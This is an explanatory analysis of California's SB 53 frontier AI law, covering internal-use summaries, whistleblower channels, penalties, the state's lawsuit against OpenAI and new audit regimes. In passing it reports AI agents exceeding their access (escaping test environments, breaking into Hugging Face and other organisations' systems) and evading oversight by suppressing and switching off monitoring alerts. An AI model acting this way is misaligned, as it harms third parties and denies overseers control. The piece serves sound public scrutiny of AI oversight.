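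Computing power has a common unit, so readers could compare this figure across companies if the state published it under each company's name and the companies defined automation the same way. If one company counted every request its engineers made to a coding assistant, and another counted only agents that run experiments unsupervised, the second would look more cautious even if it weren't.

### What companies publish about internal use

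Each framework must include a passage on internal use. Beyond that, the public learns only what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI has mostly described particular events and tests, including the unreleased model that posted to GitHub, in a July 2026 account, and the Hugging Face intrusion, in an August history. Its Astra report also compares how two models behaved on its staff's coding tasks.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its working habits. Its February risk report covers how far staff let its coding agent work without review, and its August report covers gaps in its monitoring.

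These disclosures are useful, but they cover different things, so a reader can't tell from them whether OpenAI's staff review more of their agents' actions than Anthropic's staff do, or whether Anthropic's models would get fewer flags for misbehaviour on the coding tasks that OpenAI used. For Google, Meta and xAI, a reader has little beyond short passages in their frameworks, which are too vague to show how staff use the models.

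Both OpenAI and Anthropic have figures for models that got out of control during testing, but comparing them would be misleading. In about 141,000 test logs, Anthropic found three cases in which a model got into another organisation's systems. The Attorney General's office, which is suing OpenAI, says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's count may include less serious events, and it isn't clear how many tests the company searched.

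Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. OpenAI and other companies often revealed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing these incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI keeps that promise, the public will learn far more about its incidents than SB 53 requires. But the policy doesn't cover the routine use of unreleased models, and readers could compare companies only if others adopted the same policy.

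### Who can report from inside

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, while an engineer who builds the company's billing system almost certainly wouldn't. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties is a harder case because the act doesn't specify how much responsibility for risk is enough.

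Covered employees have four routes:

| Route | What the employee must believe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline | Reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act | The Attorney General may pass the report on within government, and will include it in an anonymous yearly account after reviewing it |
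| A federal authority | The same | No public account under the act |
| A manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem | The same | No public account under the act |
| An anonymous internal process, at large frontier developers only | Good faith that the information points to such a danger or breach | The company updates the employee every month, and its officers and directors see the reports every quarter |

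A company doesn't have to share an anonymous report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. State officials must also keep the names of hotline callers and their employers confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

The list of people to whom a covered employee may report doesn't include journalists, the public or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the internal-use summaries and accepts incident reports from anyone. An employee who thought a summary was false would therefore be safer telling the Attorney General than Cal OES.

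The act forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees for protected reports, or using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. If a company dismisses a safety researcher after she makes a protected report, she has to show in court that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether denying it would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

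These protections exclude some of the people who know the most, including employees outside the safety teams and contractors such as outside testers. The November recommendations would extend them to contractors and former employees. Employees outside the safety teams still have California's general whistleblower protection, which covers reports of lawbreaking but may not help an engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

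The employee provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do, including incidents with smaller models and thefts of weights that only damage property. This affects which employees are protected. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a smaller model and use it to steal from a few bank accounts. The company wouldn't have to report that to Cal OES, but an employee whose job is to prevent such thefts is covered, and might not be under the narrower definition. To use the channel, that employee would still need to believe that the company had created a danger of catastrophe or broken the act, and a small theft might not be evidence of either.

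From 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report on employee complaints, but it won't include those that went only to a manager, a federal agency or the company's anonymous process. It also has to leave out anything that could expose an employee, which may be most of the detail because the industry has so few large companies. A total of zero could mean that employees saw no danger, that they settled their concerns internally, or that they didn't trust the channel.

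The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for people who report from inside AI companies. Its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* praised California's working group for stressing whistleblowing but said the working group's recommendations fell short of international best practice.

### Whether a confidential channel helps people who can't see it

Supporters of confidential reporting expect companies to be franker with officials than with the public, and the act gives that hope some support. Its redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so a developer can't use it to black out part of an internal-use summary. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so a company that played down a danger to Cal OES could face a penalty. But because the developer is writing a summary, it can leave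 out an awkward result without marking the gap.

There is some evidence that confidentiality alone doesn't make a company open. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

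OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations, and a company under investigation has more reason to be guarded than one filing a routine summary. Still, the state was apparently struggling to get detailed answers from a company already required to report to it confidentially.

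Legal exposure is a stronger argument. A written summary records what a company knew about a danger and when. If an accident follows, the state could try to obtain the summary in court, which gives the company a reason to fix the problems it describes, but also a reason to describe them vaguely.

Employee reports could help the public more, because they make it riskier for developers to publish false documents. A safety researcher who knows that the company isn't following its framework can tell the Attorney General, who can then seek a penalty. Readers therefore have somewhat more reason to believe what a developer publishes. But the same protection applies at every frontier developer, so it gives readers no reason to trust one company's claims more than another's.

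Another argument is that the state will make better laws with the evidence that Singer and Phillips-Robins, as well as Ziosi, expect SB 53 to generate. But the summaries reach few people. The act doesn't mention forwarding them to the Legislature, so lawmakers deciding how to regulate internal use may never see them.

Cal OES can still use what it learns. According to the Governor of California, the California Government Operations Agency consulted the office while preparing the November recommendations. Internal use is one of the main subjects of those recommendations, so the summaries may have influenced them, but nobody outside the government can tell.

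California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers little sign that the confidential channels helped. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Neither claim depends on an SB 53 filing. An employee may have tipped off the Attorney General privately, but the public wouldn't know.

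Critics object that secrecy keeps everyone else from reacting. Suppose one company finds that its monitoring misses a third of the unsafe actions its internal agents take, while a rival's misses one in fifty. Both report this only to Cal OES. Customers can't tell which company is safer, researchers can't study why its monitoring works better, and the rival can't prove its advantage without publishing its result. The "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for depends on those groups seeing the difference. Cal OES would see it, but the act doesn't give the office power to order the first company to improve.

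Under the November recommendations, companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and the state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. In a September executive order, Newsom had also asked for ways to have independent organisations verify the risk assessments that companies file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). These changes would make the confidential filings more useful to the state, but they wouldn't help customers or researchers choose between companies unless the state also published information about each one.

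For now, the employee channel probably helps the public somewhat, because a company that publishes a false account of its safety work risks being reported by its own staff. The case for the internal-use summaries is weaker. They could help if officials read them closely and act on them, but the law requires neither.

### How Cal OES takes in the filings

Cal OES had no official reporting system at first, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, told them to use the contact details on the office's website until one was ready. Cal OES now takes the summaries through the same online portal as incident reports.

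The portal's public page repeats the act's sentence on internal-use summaries but gives no template or list of what to include. The linked form may have fields for more information. Without a common format, even officials may find it hard to compare companies' summaries.

The page doesn't list the number of filings, and Jonathan Snow of Cal OES didn't give one at the August hearing. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't distinguish incident reports from internal-use summaries, so his answer isn't evidence that either company had sent a summary.

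Lawmakers discussed SB 53 again at an oversight hearing on 27 October. Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of AI bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Members can introduce them from 7 December. A bill could require Cal OES to publish a list of filings while keeping their contents confidential.

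### Evidence to look for next

Cal OES could name the large developers that have sent an internal-use summary and give the dates, which would show whether all of them are filing and how often. Developers could also publish the dates, and the act doesn't stop them from publishing the summaries with sensitive details removed. If one large developer did so, customers and journalists could ask the others why they hadn't.

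A public records request could test how much the act keeps secret. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments from disclosure, but arguably not the letters in which developers set their filing schedules. If Cal OES released those letters, outsiders would at least learn which companies file every three months and which chose a longer interval. Cal OES might claim another exemption, and a court would then have to decide.

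The Attorney General's first yearly report on employee complaints, due from January 2027, will be more useful if it separates alleged dangers from alleged breaches of the act and gives the number that led to an investigation. Companies could also publish the number of complaints made through their anonymous internal processes. Many internal complaints and none to the state might mean that companies were resolving problems themselves, or that employees were afraid to go further.

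The lawsuit against OpenAI could be the most direct test of the internal-use summaries, if the company's filings from before July 2026 come out in court. If OpenAI warned Cal OES about weak containment and nobody acted, the fault would lie with the state's handling of the summaries. If OpenAI assessed the problem but left it out of the summaries, that would suggest companies are less candid in private than supporters of the channel expect. If OpenAI filed no summary, the Legislature would need to ask whether the law required one.

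## Whether outsiders can check what developers publish

OpenAI's and Anthropic's release reports contain each company's claims about itself, so a company that exaggerated its testing could look better than one that ran every test it described. Readers would have reason to believe the claims if companies faced penalties for publishing false ones, or if an independent person had access to their records. SB 53 provides penalties, though only for large frontier developers. In September 2026, California began setting up a system of independent auditors, but it did not require any developer to hire one.

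### What a false claim can cost

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. It also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

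- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a banned statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- doesn't comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a customer or rival who spots a false claim has to hope that office acts on it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for doing so.

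The size of a fine could depend on how a court counts violations, because the act doesn't define what makes up a single violation. If a developer promised to monitor all its internal agents and then monitored none for 30 days, a court might find one violation or 30.

The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company writes that its test environment has no internet access, and an agent then reaches the internet through a flaw nobody knew about. The statement was false, but the exemption probably covers it. If an engineer had reported the flaw a month earlier and the company repeated the statement anyway, it would be hard to call that reasonable. Readers of the published document can't see the engineer's report, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

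The word "materially" gives developers more leeway. METR called a sentence about an employee survey inaccurate, but a court would probably allow it because Anthropic had disclosed the original answers elsewhere. An expert reviewer can therefore reasonably object to a claim that is still lawful.

The act also imposes no general duty to act on a danger. ARI pointed out that it wouldn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk the developer had identified in a model already on the market. Only a promise in the developer's own framework could create such a duty.

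### Whether the law rewards smaller promises

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise. A company that promises only to consider outside testing can hardly break its promise, so it is in a safer legal position than one that promises to have outsiders test every model before release.

ARI warned that a developer can also discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". SB 53 allows 30 days to justify a change, so a developer could drop a promised test at the start of July, release the model a week later and explain the change at the end of the month.

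Liability under SB 53 could explain why the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for California are loosely worded. But both companies also loosened their voluntary policies, and competition explains that better than liability does.

The size of the fine is another reason for doubt. Suppose that keeping a promise to finish an outside test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $20 million. If the Attorney General has a one in ten chance of finding out about a breach, and the court would impose the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $100,000, or 0.5% of the cost of keeping the promise. That wouldn't make a company keep an expensive promise. It also wouldn't give the company much reason to avoid making one, so critics who think the fines are too small to matter can't also blame them for weak promises.

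The risk of litigation could instead explain the cautious wording. A lawsuit exposes a company's internal messages, takes up its managers' time and may alarm its investors, which could cost it far more than $1 million. Lawyers who advise on a framework will consider this. The risk probably affects a framework's wording more than its subjects, because the act requires every large developer to address the same ten topics, and the easiest way to address one is to say what the developer "may" do.

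The main argument against worrying about the incentive is that readers can see which developers promised less, but that helps only if someone responds. A minimum standard would address the problem more directly. ARI gave the example of the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

### What the Attorney General sued over

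No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public so far. The closest thing to enforcement is the state's action against OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The release says his office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

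The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance statute. It doesn't cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes both claims without mentioning SB 53.

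SB 53 could still matter to the first claim. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" conduct, a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute, so the state could argue that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by breaking SB 53. The complaint's opening paragraphs instead rely on OpenAI's general assurances about safety and its alleged failure to live up to them.

Still, the allegations are close to the ones SB 53 was written for. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. But an internal policy may contain promises that the framework doesn't, so proving the allegation wouldn't automatically prove a violation of the act.

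There are several plausible reasons for relying on the older law:

- SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state wants to use assurances that OpenAI gave over many years.
- SB 53's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face intrusion came nowhere near that scale of harm.
- The act's penalty section provides only for fines. In the lawsuit, the state is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for the company to give up any profits from it.

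IBTimes UK reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 times OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents counts as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation, as California courts have done in some consumer cases.

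Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the intrusion that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Transparency laws are supposed to encourage this kind of candour, but if it mainly helps the state to sue, other companies may publish less about their own failures.

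An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state seems to be singling out one company for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into systems they shouldn't have. OpenAI's argument is a fair reply to the charge that it was unusually careless, but a weaker reply to the charge that it misled people, since it could have described its own safeguards wrongly even if its rivals had the same problem.

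NPR reports that the figure of 80 is higher than the total OpenAI had disclosed or the total outside researchers had found. Anyone comparing developers by their published incidents would have undercounted OpenAI's without knowing by how much. The state hasn't published an equivalent figure for any other developer, so the figure can't be used to rank OpenAI against them. More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, Bonta said the extent of the company's violations was "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

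No court has ruled on any of this. A ruling for the state would suggest that a company can still be taken to court over a promise it left out of its SB 53 framework, which would weaken one reason for having two documents. It might also lead companies to write both documents more vaguely.

### What private plaintiffs can do

Advocacy groups are trying to use the same law without waiting for the state. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), published on 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, of developing AI that the companies can't control. The groups want a court order, not damages.

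Private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, have to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. They might also try to use a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" part of their claim. A court would then have to decide whether the Legislature barred such claims when it reserved the act's penalties for the Attorney General.

The groups build much of their case from the companies' own words, including Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files with the federal government before selling shares to the public. In the version amended on 10 November, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Federal securities law makes a company liable to investors for material errors in such a filing, and the damages can be far larger than SB 53's fines.

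The filing's warning about how bad the worst incident could be doesn't contradict the "very low alignment risk" that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 cites for an earlier model, because that rating is about how likely a particular model is to cause harm by misbehaving. But if a company's safety documents and investor filings did contradict each other, a reader could find the contradiction without special access. Google and Meta, whose shares already trade publicly, also have to describe their risks to investors.

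### Auditors that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about who may audit AI companies. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, one of them, AB 1405, will make it illegal from 1 January 2029 to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify.

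The new rules might not cover METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic wrote those reports under a voluntary policy, so a review of them doesn't obviously assess compliance with any state law. The public has so far learned the most from this kind of outside review.

Registered auditors have to meet these conditions, among others:

- They can't take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
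- They can't evaluate their own earlier work.
- They can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- They have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as SB 53 makes a developer keep the unredacted version of a published document.

Each audit report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, any fixes for the problems found, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also include a signed statement on compliance. These reports would be the most direct check so far on whether a developer keeps its promises. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts.

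SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. Auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks may become state-credentialed Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but an audit under SB 813 could help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the summary, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

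An audit can also create legal risk for a developer, because a plaintiff could use the report to show that the company knew about the problems it lists. A developer that suspects problems may therefore prefer not to have them in writing, while one that expects a clean report still has good reason to order an audit.

Economists have a well-known argument that voluntary disclosure can distinguish stronger companies from weaker ones when readers notice who is silent and disclosure is cheap. If confident developers publish their audits, readers can start to treat silence as a bad sign, and then even middling developers will want an audit to show that they aren't the worst. It isn't certain that readers will notice who is silent, or that audits will be cheap. Some developer also has to publish first, because if all five leading developers decline, readers learn nothing about any of them from their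 silence.

California could have required audits, as it did for companion chatbots in the same session. According to a WilmerHale review on Mondaq, SB 1119 requires companies that run these chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue. Lawmakers may have thought it easier to audit a chatbot's protections for children than a company's defences against a catastrophe. The contrast shows that the state was willing to require an audit once it thought auditors would know what to look for.

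### What Newsom's order adds

Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom issued on 18 September, speeds up both audit laws by about a year. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO. The law-firm summary gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027 as the date the register of auditors opens. Either way, an IVO is unlikely to verify anything for a frontier developer before the second half of 2027.

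The order also asked the agency to work with national experts and report by 16 November on whether four ideas were feasible and would be effective:

- placing IVOs on site at frontier developers;
- having IVOs independently verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, verified by the government;
- wider incident reporting that would cover loss of control.

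The first two would deal with different failures. An annual check of documents might show that a company had described its monitoring wrongly, but it would have been little use between the May escape from OpenAI's test environment and the July attack. An embedded verifier might have heard about the escape when the internal team did, and could have asked what the company was doing about it. But an embedded verifier depends on the company for access every day and may come to see things as its staff do.

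An executive order binds state agencies, so requiring every large developer to accept verification would almost certainly take another law, whatever the experts recommended in November.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law called SB 315. Californians might also benefit from these audits, because the same few companies sell their models in both states. Anthropic or Google would have little reason to run a separate safety programme for Illinois.

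NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. NPR calls the agreement nonbinding, and the WilmerHale review describes the companies' federal vision as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

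| Scheme | Must a large developer have an independent audit? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as amended in July 2025 and later cut | Yes, every year | Would have started in 2030 |
| SB 53, as signed | No | – |
| AB 1405 and SB 813 | No, but auditors must register | Registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | From 2028 |
| White House accord | Promised, with no legal duty | Signed September 2026 |

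A company that signed the accord but never hired an auditor would not break any law by that alone. But if it told customers it was following the accord, it could face the kind of unfair-competition claim that California has brought against OpenAI. The accord could also produce results before any of the laws do, because its signatories can start immediately. Outsiders will be able to tell whether the signatories have started only if they publish something.

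### What an auditor could establish

Some claims are much easier to audit than others. The table assumes an auditor with full access to the company's records and staff.

| Published claim | What an outsider can check now | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score on a named test | Sometimes the score, by running the same questions | The logs, the scoring method and any runs the company left out |
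| The company monitors its agents | Very little, until something goes wrong | A sample of the agents' actions, and whether anyone reviewed them |
| The model's weights are secure | Almost nothing | The controls, including by trying to get past them |
| A redaction was necessary | Whether the stated reason is plausible | The full text |
| The safeguards were good enough for release | Who decided, if the company names them | Whether the company followed its own process |

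An audit helps least with the last row. An auditor can confirm that a committee met, read the test results and made a recommendation. But whether the committee was right to think the safeguards sufficient is a scientific judgement, and auditors have no settled method for checking it.

The Mondaq summary of AB 1405 lists what an audit report must contain but mentions no duty to publish it. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, but those reports cover the IVOs' own standards, methods, governance and funding, so a reader might learn nothing from them about the developers being verified. The audits that lawmakers cut from SB 53 in 2025 would at least have contributed to a yearly public report.

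Even a published result could mislead if all it gave was a pass or a fail. Consider two invented companies whose auditors measure how many of their agents' riskier actions a person reviews:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What its framework promises | Review every risky action | Review risky actions "where appropriate" |
| What the auditor finds | 97% reviewed | 40% reviewed |
| Result against its own framework | Fail | Pass |

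Company A is more careful than Company B but fails the audit because it broke its promise. For the same reason, A would violate SB 53's duty to comply, while B would not. If the auditors published the percentages, readers could tell which company reviews more. To help outsiders compare developers, an audit law would therefore need a short list of things that every auditor measures in the same way, whatever the company promised.

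### Checking a sample of claims

If the lawsuit against OpenAI reaches discovery, it may give the first real evidence of how far published claims can be trusted. Lawyers for the state could then compare OpenAI's public statements about its monitoring with its engineers' messages to one another from the time. The evidence would cover only one company and the subjects of the state's suit, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI's other claims, or its rivals' claims, were true.

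A fairer test would be for an auditor to list every checkable statement in a developer's framework and recent release reports, pick some at random and look for the evidence behind each. The sample has to be reasonably large. If a tenth of a developer's claims were false, an auditor who checked 10 would have about a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong, and checking 30 would reduce that to about 4%. Checking 30 claims for each of five developers is manageable, and the companies could agree to it under the White House accord without waiting for a new law.

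Ranking the developers by accuracy would be much harder. To have a good chance of telling a company with 5% false claims from one with 10%, an auditor would need to check more than 400 claims at each, which is probably more than their documents contain. A sample of 30 claims could show that one company's documents are unreliable, but it couldn't rank four mostly honest companies.
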